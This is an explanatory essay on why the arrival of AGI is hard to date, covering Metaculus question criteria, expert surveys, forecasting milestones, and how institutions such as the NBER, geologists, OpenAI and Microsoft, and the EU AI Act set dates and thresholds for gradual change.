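A Metaculus user, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, wrote the easier question. A single system has to meet four conditions:

- Pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award from an old chatbot contest.
- Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where it takes common sense to work out what a word like "it" refers to.
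- Match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT papers.
- Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", according to the text reproduced in Our World in Data (2023). For example, it should be able to explain its answer to an exam problem, or name the objects in the game while playing. This rules out four specialised programs joined together.

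In February 2026 Mollick thought the Atari game was the only condition still unmet, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test and earlier models with meeting the other two conditions. But GPT-4.5 had convinced ordinary judges in five-minute chats. Metaculus's administrators took the condition to mean a test by reasonably well-informed judges who are trying to expose the machine, and pointed out that judges in past Loebner contests had set the chatbots Winograd puzzles. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this condition is the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge could ask for something that AI companies forbid their models to provide. A model that politely refused would reveal that it was a machine, so it could fail for a reason unrelated to its intelligence.

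Frontier models now solve research-level mathematics, so they easily have the ability that the SAT condition was meant to test. But the condition also requires that a model was trained on fewer than ten SAT papers, which may be impossible to confirm or even to meet. Companies don't publish their training data, and a model trained on much of the internet has very likely seen at least ten.

GPT-6 Astra could probably learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, since it learned dozens of unfamiliar games for ARC-AGI-3. But somebody still has to run the test under the right conditions and publish the result, and an AI company gains little from beating a game from the 1980s.

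A question with several conditions resolves on the date the last one is met. If each of four conditions has an 80% chance of being met by a given year, and the chances are independent, the chance that all four are met is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The chances are not independent in practice, since a better model tends to do better at everything, but one neglected condition can still delay the resolution.

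That may be why the estimates for the two questions have moved so differently:

| When Metaculus showed the estimate | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| About October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | – |
| Between July and October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| After 10 November 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 |

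The estimated date for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* moved more than three years closer over roughly a year. The weaker question's estimate went from October 2027 to June 2028 and back to September 2027, though AI improved a great deal in that time. That estimate had been 18 October 2025 when someone opened *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money market on Manifold. One trader bet against it, citing the Atari game and the rule about a unified system.

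### A model Ferrari, and the date that counts

The general question has harder conditions, which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* copied in March 2026. The Turing test lasts two hours and includes images and audio. The system must average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many fields, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. A frontier model should now be able to meet the exam and programming conditions. Finally, given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent.

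Many definitions of AGI leave out physical tasks, so someone who uses one could believe that AGI arrived in September 2026 and still sensibly forecast 2030 on Metaculus.

According to Manifold's copy of the rules, any of three events resolves this question: a direct demonstration that one system meets all the conditions, a "confident credible statement" by its developers that it can do so, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. Brockman's announcement in September didn't meet the second condition because he said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but didn't say that Astra could pass a two-hour Turing test or build a model car.

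The date that counts is the first day on which somebody publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the committee accepts it only later. If a company presents a system in March 2027 and the committee rules in 2029 that it qualified, the answer is March 2027, and everyone who was forecasting in 2028 was predicting an event that had already happened. So while a question is still open, a system may already have met the conditions without anyone having shown this to the committee's satisfaction.

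Users have argued for years about whether particular conditions have been met, but both Metaculus questions were still open, with no final ruling, when last checked. Metaculus has a resolution council for contested resolutions, according to Longterm Wiki. A committee can deal with a badly worded condition, but forecasters then have to predict the committee's decision as well as the technology. The Manifold market on weak AGI went further and relied on "industry experts" to agree that it had arrived. One trader refused to bet on those terms because they considered such experts biased.

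Questions about what people say are much easier to resolve. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI, and resolved the question as "no". Anyone could check that answer, but it was evidence only of how OpenAI publicized GPT-5 and didn't show whether the model was AGI.

A system can also meet a question's precise criteria without being what people mean by AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a market on whether its creator will be comfortable applying the term "AGI" to the system that resolves Metaculus's general question. Its few traders put a 76% chance on the creator not being comfortable. The creator worried that a rigid model, unable to develop truly new capabilities for itself, might still meet the criteria.

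### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Surveys of experts use broader wording instead of specific tests involving model cars and Atari games, but this causes other problems. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and her colleagues carried out in 2023 and published in 2024, the forecasts for AI doing every task (2047) and every occupation (2116) were 69 years apart.

These dates are in the wrong order as well as too far apart. Because occupations consist of tasks, for any year *t*:

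P(every occupation by *t*) ≥ P(every task by *t*)

The date for occupations should therefore be the same or earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes the automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as ability. Needing deployment would explain a later date for occupations, but both survey questions were about feasibility. A more likely explanation is that "every occupation" makes people picture particular jobs, such as surgeon or nursery teacher, while "every task" stays abstract.

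A smaller change of wording also matters. Researchers can ask for the chance that machines will reach a milestone by a certain year, or for the year by which the chance will be 50%. Someone with consistent beliefs would give answers that agree, but such differences in framing can move the estimate by 10 to 15 years, according to Sarma and colleagues. The median for the question about tasks moved by about as much in one year, from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023, while the median for occupations moved 48 years, from 2164 to 2116.

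The 2023 survey results are now dated, because the respondents had never seen a model that could do a day's work by itself. In early 2026 it was still the most recent large survey that Sarma and colleagues could cite. They also mention the newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which released its first results in November 2025. A longitudinal panel surveys the same people repeatedly, which makes it easier to tell whether answers changed because people changed their minds or because different people responded.

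Opinion can now change faster than anyone can publish a survey. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Wiblin also recorded a video about why experts had come to expect AGI later, but many of them were changing their minds again by the time he released it.

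### In the laboratory or in the field

Even a perfectly consistent expert would need to know which stage of AGI's arrival the question is about. The software engineer Steve Newman describes two stages in his 2023 essay *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab*, published in Second Thoughts. One is a single human-level system that fills a data centre, and the other is a service that will send a factory a thousand affordable robot workers on Monday morning. A forecast can be about either. His example is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which gives that probability for human-level robots being widely available at less than $25 an hour. Someone who expected the first laboratory system in 2035 could agree with that estimate.

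Newman lists ten things that have to improve between the laboratory and the field, including cost, speed, reliability and the supply of chips. He calculates the delay for cost. If the cost of running a given level of AI falls tenfold every two years, then a system that costs *C* dollars an hour will reach a target price *P* after:

years = 2 × log₁₀(C/P)

A system that starts at $1,000 an hour takes a little over three years to reach $25 an hour and six years to reach $1, a price Newman considers profoundly transformative. Cost alone could therefore put two correct answers to "when will AGI arrive?" several years apart, not counting any time needed to build robots or change regulations.

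Newman's estimates of how quickly costs fall are more than three years old, and the first system might cost far more or less than $1,000 an hour. But these estimates don't affect his main point, which is that the relevant stage depends on why somebody wants the forecast. A few expert-level systems in one laboratory might be enough to help design a biological weapon, self-improving AI might need thousands or millions of virtual workers, and a transformed economy would need many millions, probably with bodies. Newman therefore wants forecasters to give "a map of the rollout, not a single date".

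Another proposal keeps the single date but bases it on several events. Historians sometimes do this for the end of the Middle Ages, which they date by the fall of Constantinople in 1453, the Gutenberg Bible of about 1455, Columbus's first voyage in 1492 or Luther's theses of 1517. The average date of these political, technological and religious turning points is about 1479. For AI, forecasters might similarly combine a scientific result, a level of business use, a change in employment and a major treaty.

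No turning point on that list happened in 1479, and the 64-year span between the first event and the last is more informative about the transition than the average is. An average also can't be calculated until every event has happened, so if one never does, there is no date. Forecasters could avoid this by listing five events in advance and using the median. The date would then be that of the third event to occur, even if the last two never happened. Forecasters would still have to choose the right five without the historians' hindsight, and in 1455 it would have taken unusual foresight to include a printed Bible.

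### Milestones instead of AGI

Many forecasters have responded by replacing AGI with several narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a sequence that starts inside AI companies. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the milestones, and its forecasters have since restated the first two as choices that a company could face:

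| Milestone | What would count as its arrival | Latest forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Medians from August 2026: November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI | November 2026: likely during 2027 |
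| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI equals or beats the best human specialists at almost every kind of mental work | November 2026: 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

The August medians are from Daniel Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Eli Lifland, respectively, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The November forecasts are from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) and assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. They imply that the first milestone will probably arrive by the end of 2027 too, since an AI that can do all of a company's research can also do its coding.

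Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts mainly because METR found that AI research at Anthropic had sped up. They took this to mean that AI had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times what it was before. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They tried several simple ways of projecting when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, and most gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Several of these methods rely on data from the same company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

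The definitions are hard to test directly, because no company is likely to lay off all its engineers to resolve a forecast. Forecasters need something they can measure, and must guess what value corresponds to the milestone. They first used METR's time horizons. Lifland and colleagues admit that it is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If horizons double every four months, as he then thought, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. It was reasonable for him to revise his estimate after seeing a new model, but anyone who saw only the new date might have attributed the whole change to faster progress.

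By August the group preferred to measure uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. In the simplest version, the part of uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months until Automated Coder = *d* × log₂[(*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)]

Here *u* is the present uplift, *U* is the uplift that an Automated Coder would give, and *d* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo estimated these at 2, 20 and 5, which gives a wait of about 21 months, until May 2028. But the present uplift is disputed. Anthropic's staff had put theirs at about 4 in April, which shortens the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study that probably understated the benefit, lengthens it to more than 44 months. The shortest and longest waits differ by over two and a half years, entirely because of disagreement about how useful AI already was.

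### Smaller grey zones

Milestones would remove the grey zone if each had a clear first day, but the Automated Coder doesn't have one, because the AI Futures Project has described it in two ways that could come true at different times. The 2025 version can replace a project's entire coding staff, while the later version requires only that the company would rather lose its engineers than its AI.

The second condition can be much easier to meet. Suppose engineers without AI produce one unit of software a month and engineers with AI produce *u* units. If the AI working alone could produce a fraction *a* of what they produce together, the company would rather keep the AI when:

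*a* × *u* > 1, or *a* > 1/*u*

With an uplift of 20, the AI alone has to produce only a little over 5% of the joint output. A company could pass this test and still lose nearly 95% of its production if it fired its engineers. To replace the whole staff without loss, *a* would have to be close to 1. This creates a new grey zone between 5% and nearly 100%, and nobody knows whether it would last weeks or years. The Superhuman AI Researcher has the same problem, since a company could prefer AI alone to the best people without AI and still get more from people and AI together.

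In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed a more dramatic milestone, a self-sufficient population of AI systems. If every human suddenly died, these systems could keep their power stations and chip factories running and go on making copies of themselves indefinitely. She thought this would more likely than not happen within ten years. The definition deliberately includes deployment, so an AI that could run a power station but isn't connected to the robots it would need may not count. Cotra prefers this milestone to phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks", which people can interpret very differently. But she expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few humans still involved are essential.

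So milestones divide the grey zone into smaller ones rather than remove it. This still helps, because people can agree about one milestone while disagreeing about the next. Two forecasters might dispute whether the Automated Coder has arrived but both be certain that there is no self-sufficient AI population. When forecasters disagree about a milestone, they also have a clearer idea of what to investigate than when they disagree about AGI. For the Automated Coder, they can ask what a company's AI can build without its engineers, which the company could test by giving the AI a project of its own for a month.

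Milestones also address the shortage of resolved AGI forecasts, which Sarma and colleagues consider a major gap in the field. If a weather forecaster says "70% chance of rain" on a hundred days, we can check whether it rained on about seventy of them. The first AGI will arrive at most once, so we can learn almost nothing from a single forecast of its date about whether the forecaster is usually right. A series of smaller milestones gives us more forecasts to check, such as the AI Futures Project's forecast about the pace of research in November, which was wrong.

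Better milestones would still leave other gaps. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI models often reach the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years, that outsiders can't continuously observe what AI companies' models can do, and that few independent researchers test the influential forecasting models. They also found that people in the same organisations, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how AI will develop, and changing the wording of milestones wouldn't resolve it.

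Even their own proposals are partly vague. They want governments to reconsider any plans that assume AGI will arrive late if AI can complete "multiweek" software projects by itself, or if more than half of AI research is "substantially automated". METR estimates that Astra can complete tasks about one working week long with a 50% success rate, which falls short of the first condition. The second depends on what counts as "substantially", and on whether half means half of the tasks, the hours or the useful discoveries.

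Anthropic has said it expects "powerful AI" by early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described such AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, tries to restate it precisely enough to be proved true or false, and considers it unlikely to come true. AI has since helped solve many well-known open problems in mathematics, but when models designed AI tests for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. Anthropic and its critics could both claim next spring to have been right about the same systems unless people agree on which fields are relevant and how many count as "most".

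## What happens when an institution has to declare a date or a threshold?

Metaculus can leave a question about AGI open for years without much harm, but other institutions have to give an answer because a public record, a law or a payment depends on it. Economists and geologists have set dates or thresholds for gradual changes unrelated to AI.

### A recession declared a year late

In the United States, a small committee of academic economists decides when each recession began. It belongs to the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, and the government publishes no rival dates. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. A recession starts just after the month in which activity peaks. The committee looks at six monthly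 series covering jobs, incomes, spending, sales and industrial output, but has no fixed rule for weighting them.

The economic series that the NBER's dating committee tracks rarely peak together. Hall, who chaired the committee for 46 years, calls this the basic problem of the job in *The business cycle dating process*. For the recession that came with the financial crisis, *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* chose December 2007 as the peak. Employment had peaked in November 2007 according to one survey and in December according to another, industrial production in January 2008, and sales in June. The official estimate of total output that adds up incomes peaked in the third quarter of 2007, while the one that adds up products was still rising in the second quarter of 2008. Payroll employment, which the committee considers the most reliable measure of jobs, had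 fallen every month since December.

By the time the committee announced this date, the recession was a year old and the bank Lehman Brothers had been bankrupt for eleven weeks. Other recessions took less time to declare, but some of them were also shorter:

| Peak | Committee's announcement | Delay in months | End of the recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | June 1980 | 5 | July 1980 |
| July 1981 | January 1982 | 6 | November 1982 |
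| July 1990 | April 1991 | 9 | March 1991 |
| March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 | November 2001 |
| December 2007 | December 2008 | 12 | June 2009 |
| February 2020 | June 2020 | 4 | April 2020 |

In 1991 and 2020, the National Bureau of Economic Research's Business Cycle Dating Committee announced that a US recession had begun after it had already ended. In 2001, it made the announcement in the recession's last month. The committee has taken even longer to declare that a recession is over, 15 months on average.

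The NBER committee that dates US recessions deliberately waits before announcing one. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* explains that the members want to be sure enough that, even if the economy recovered the day after their announcement, they would keep the recession in the record and count the recovery as a new expansion. The committee has not changed a date since it started in 1978. Frankel writes in *What's in a Recession* that the priority is "not to be the fastest, but to be definitive", since many others already estimate the odds of a recession as it happens.

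The press often uses a faster rule, two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, but that would have missed the recession of 2001. The committee can also move quickly when a change is large enough. In 2020 activity fell so far, in so many industries, that the members declared a recession without waiting to see whether the decline would last.

### An epoch that geologists turned down

Officially, we live in the Holocene, an epoch that began 11,700 years ago, after the last ice age. Supporters of a new epoch, the Anthropocene, think people have changed the planet so much that the Holocene is over.

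A proposal for a new geological epoch has to pass through several layers of committees. The Anthropocene Working Group, formed in 2009, answered to a subcommission of the International Commission on Stratigraphy, which is part of the International Union of Geological Sciences (*Anthropocene dust-up*, 2024). The working group also had to find a "golden spike", a site where a layer of rock, ice or mud marks the start of the epoch especially clearly. It chose Crawford Lake in Canada, where the mud contains plutonium from nuclear bomb tests, according to ABC 17 News' *Proposal to mark a new chapter in Earth's history rejected, scientists say*. The epoch would have started in 1952, and its sediment would have made up the top 10 to 15 centimetres of the lake bed.

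The proposal needed votes from 60% of the subcommission's 18 voting members, or 11 votes. In March 2024 it got four, with 12 against and two abstentions (Institut Botànic de Barcelona, 2024).

A geologist could vote against the Anthropocene epoch and still believe that people have transformed the Earth, because an important objection was to the proposed start date of 1952. Farmers were clearing forests thousands of years earlier, Europeans carried crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492, and Britain was burning coal on a large scale by 1700. Each of these changes reached different places at different times, but a geological epoch has to begin everywhere at once.

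Plutonium meets that requirement, because fallout from the bomb tests settled around the world within a few years. But the working group got its exact date by choosing a sudden change, not necessarily the most important one. Scientists told Eos that the markers could just as well be plastics or other manufactured materials. Some opponents would rather call the Anthropocene an "event", the word geologists use for the build-up of oxygen in the atmosphere more than two billion years ago. An event can start at different times in different places, so it doesn't need a single start date.

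The losing side also objected to how the subcommission held the vote. Its chair, Jan Zalasiewicz, had led the campaign for the epoch for nearly 15 years. Climate & Capitalism's *'Grave violation'* (2024) reports that he and his vice-chair said the vote broke the rules and asked the IUGS to annul it. Hill Heat's *Scientific Leaders* (2024) sets out two of the complaints: that only five members were eligible to vote, too few for a quorum, and that members voted before seeing an ethics report that found the working group had been held to different standards from other groups. Both outlets supported the epoch. The IUGS rejected the complaints and allowed no appeal, according to Climate & Capitalism's *IUGS Statement* (2024), and Zalasiewicz said he would resign.

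The Anthropocene proposal fell seven votes short, so small irregularities would not have changed the result, though a subcommission with different members might have. When IUGS (2024) approved the rejection, it added that people would keep using the word "Anthropocene". The decision was about whether the Anthropocene fits a chart that needs one worldwide starting date. An institution's refusal to declare AGI might likewise reflect its own rules more than the state of AI.

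### The clause that made AGI worth money

OpenAI and Microsoft tried to settle by contract when AGI would count as having arrived, and each stood to lose what the other gained. Economists and geologists, by contrast, are not paid according to the dates they choose.

In 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want an investor to control AGI. It therefore announced that it would license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Their contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", nearly the same wording as in OpenAI's charter. The public did not see this definition until May 2026, when the contract became evidence in a trial, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

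The contract let OpenAI's board decide when AGI had arrived, at which point Microsoft would lose its rights to new technology. This was a reasonable safeguard for a small research organisation, but it became a serious risk for Microsoft as the company invested $13 billion in total and built products on OpenAI's models. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that his company had been taking "a massive dependency on OpenAI". *OpenAI has an AGI problem* points out that OpenAI had an incentive to declare AGI early and Microsoft had an incentive to delay the declaration.

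A 2023 agreement added a profit threshold for AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The threshold makes no sense as a definition of intelligence, but it makes more sense as protection for investors, because OpenAI could not cut Microsoft off until its systems could generate enough profit to pay Microsoft everything it was due.

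The number was less exact than it looked, because the test was whether systems had the *ability* to generate the profits, which somebody would still have had to forecast. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, also ask what it would mean for an AI system to "generate" a profit, since a company's sales depend on much besides its models. The target may also have risen over time. A Microsoft memo from January 2023, shown at the trial, projected a return of $92 billion and mentioned increases of 20% a year from 2025. If the AGI test followed the same limits, four years of increases would have roughly doubled it. The target was a long way off in any case, since OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

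OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent in 2025 to restructure itself as a for-profit company, and the two renegotiated. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published that October, OpenAI could no longer decide alone that it had reached AGI, because an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. The terms also made the declaration less important, because Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, even if AGI arrived before then. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

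But OpenAI still had to share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel ruled. Every month without a ruling would have added $1 billion to what OpenAI owed, assuming a hypothetical revenue of $60 billion a year and the 20% share that was later reported. The Decoder criticised the companies for not saying who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. Fletcher and Khan argue that a threshold like this can reward companies for postponing a declaration, being vague about what their systems can do or letting definitions drift.

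The companies dropped the clause on 27 April 2026, six months after creating the panel. OpenAI (2026) announced that the payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Quartz (2026) noted that Microsoft would no longer need to assess whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. The reported cap is $38 billion, which at 20% corresponds to $190 billion of revenue. Both the cap and the 2030 end date can be checked without deciding what counts as AGI.

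Microsoft and OpenAI said they wanted certainty, predictability and flexibility. Field (2026) explains in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* that OpenAI also wanted to sell its products through other cloud providers and was reportedly preparing to sell shares. Investors would probably have struggled to value the company while one of its largest bills depended on the opinion of an unnamed panel. Field added that OpenAI might now never have to announce AGI, though Brockman did so voluntarily less than five months later.

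### GPT-4 goes to court

In a 2024 lawsuit, Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and now runs a rival, asked a court to rule on whether GPT-4 and a rumoured successor called Q* were AGI. He claimed that GPT-4 was "an AGI algorithm" and therefore outside the exclusive licence Microsoft obtained in 2020, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk thinks GPT-4 is AGI, sues OpenAI*. He made this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a person believes but doesn't know at first hand.

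The court never ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI. Musk withdrew his suit against OpenAI one day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, as Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reported. He then brought a broader case in federal court, again claiming that GPT-4 and two later versions had achieved a form of AGI, but that case came to depend on whether OpenAI had broken promises to remain a charity. In 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Musk's claim that a series of emails amounted to an express contract but allowed a claim that the parties' conduct had implied one, according to Reason's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025).

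When the case reached a jury in spring 2026, the judge warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, ABC News reported. The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The time limit was three years. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge agreed and dismissed the claims. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether GPT-4 was AGI.

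A court could have answered the second question by applying the contract, without choosing a theory of intelligence. If the 2020 licence used the 2019 definition, GPT-4 almost certainly fell short. More than two years after its release, even much newer agents could do very few of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Musk's lawyers instead stressed that GPT-4 reasoned better than the average person, which would make it AGI under some definitions but not obviously under this one.

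### Thresholds without the word AGI

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training instead of defining AGI. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. The developer then has to test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

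For a typical language model, a common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, and *D* is the number of word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion adjustable values on 15 trillion fragments takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion fragments, training takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and exceeds the threshold.

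The two models might be almost equally capable, so the line is arbitrary in the same way as a voting age. Its advantage is that a company can do this calculation before it trains a model, without waiting to see what the model can do. The company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the line.

But computing power is only a rough guide to ability. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations, so a new model below the threshold can be more capable than an old one above it. The count of operations also leaves out what the harness adds. The Act allows for some of this by letting the Commission change the threshold or classify a model below it as risky, and by letting a developer argue that a model above it is safe. These exceptions require some of the judgment that the threshold was meant to avoid, but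 only in unusual cases.

Anthropic chose a threshold closer to what it is worried about. Its safety policy has special requirements for when AI greatly accelerates AI progress, and they apply whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR reported that the company's progress had sped up, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of its current models.

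Including expectations makes sense for a process that could speed itself up, because precautions that begin after the acceleration is obvious may come too late. But outsiders can't check an expectation as they can check a count of operations. The wording would let a company declare the threshold met when convenient, or avoid declaring it by saying that it expected slower progress. The filing offers some protection against the second, since a company can be sued for leaving important risks out of such a document.

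### Which mistake costs more?

Suppose an institution thinks there is a probability *p* that a threshold has been crossed. Declaring it too early would cost *E*, and failing to declare it when it has been crossed would cost *L*. The expected cost of declaring is (1 − *p*) × *E*, and the expected cost of waiting is *p* × *L*, so the institution should declare when:

*p* > *E* / (*E* + *L*)

An institution should declare that a change has begun at a probability of 10% if a late declaration would do nine times as much harm as a false one, and at 90% if the reverse is true. Two institutions with the same evidence could therefore reasonably declare the same change years apart.

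The NBER's committee has good reason to wait before declaring a recession. Wrongly declaring one would damage a record that researchers rely on, while a late announcement does little harm if nobody needs it in order to act. But a government that wants to send people money during a recession needs to know sooner. If it had waited for the committee in 1991 or 2020, it would have sent the first payment after the recession had ended. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a faster trigger, a rise of half a percentage point in the three-month average unemployment rate above its low of the previous year. Her rule signalled a recession in the summer of 2024, but more than a year later the committee had still not recorded one. A government may reasonably accept the risk of making a few unnecessary payments if the rule lets it help people on time.

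Safety precautions against dangerous AI resemble the payments more than the historical record. An unneeded month of testing delays a product and costs money, while a month of unrestricted access to a model that can break into well-protected computers could do irreversible damage. An institution can reasonably start inexpensive, reversible measures such as extra monitoring when the probability that a model is dangerous is still low, and require much stronger evidence for a measure such as banning the model.

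If we apply the formula to only one decision, we miss a drawback of acting on low probabilities. An institution that declares a threshold crossed whenever the probability reaches 10% could be wrong nine times out of ten, and people would stop listening. It can reduce this problem by announcing what it is doing and why, instead of announcing that the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's filing partly did this by separating what the company expected from what it had seen.

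The formula also shows why the AGI clause was so hard to repair. It works when one institution bears the losses from both premature and late declarations, or when everyone involved wants to keep the total loss low. Under the October 2025 terms, a premature verdict would have cost Microsoft payments that OpenAI saved, and a late one would have cost OpenAI extra payments to Microsoft. Even if they had agreed on the probability that AGI had arrived, Microsoft would have wanted near certainty before a declaration, while OpenAI would have accepted much less. An independent panel could have chosen a level between the two, but the contract's published terms didn't specify how sure it had to be.
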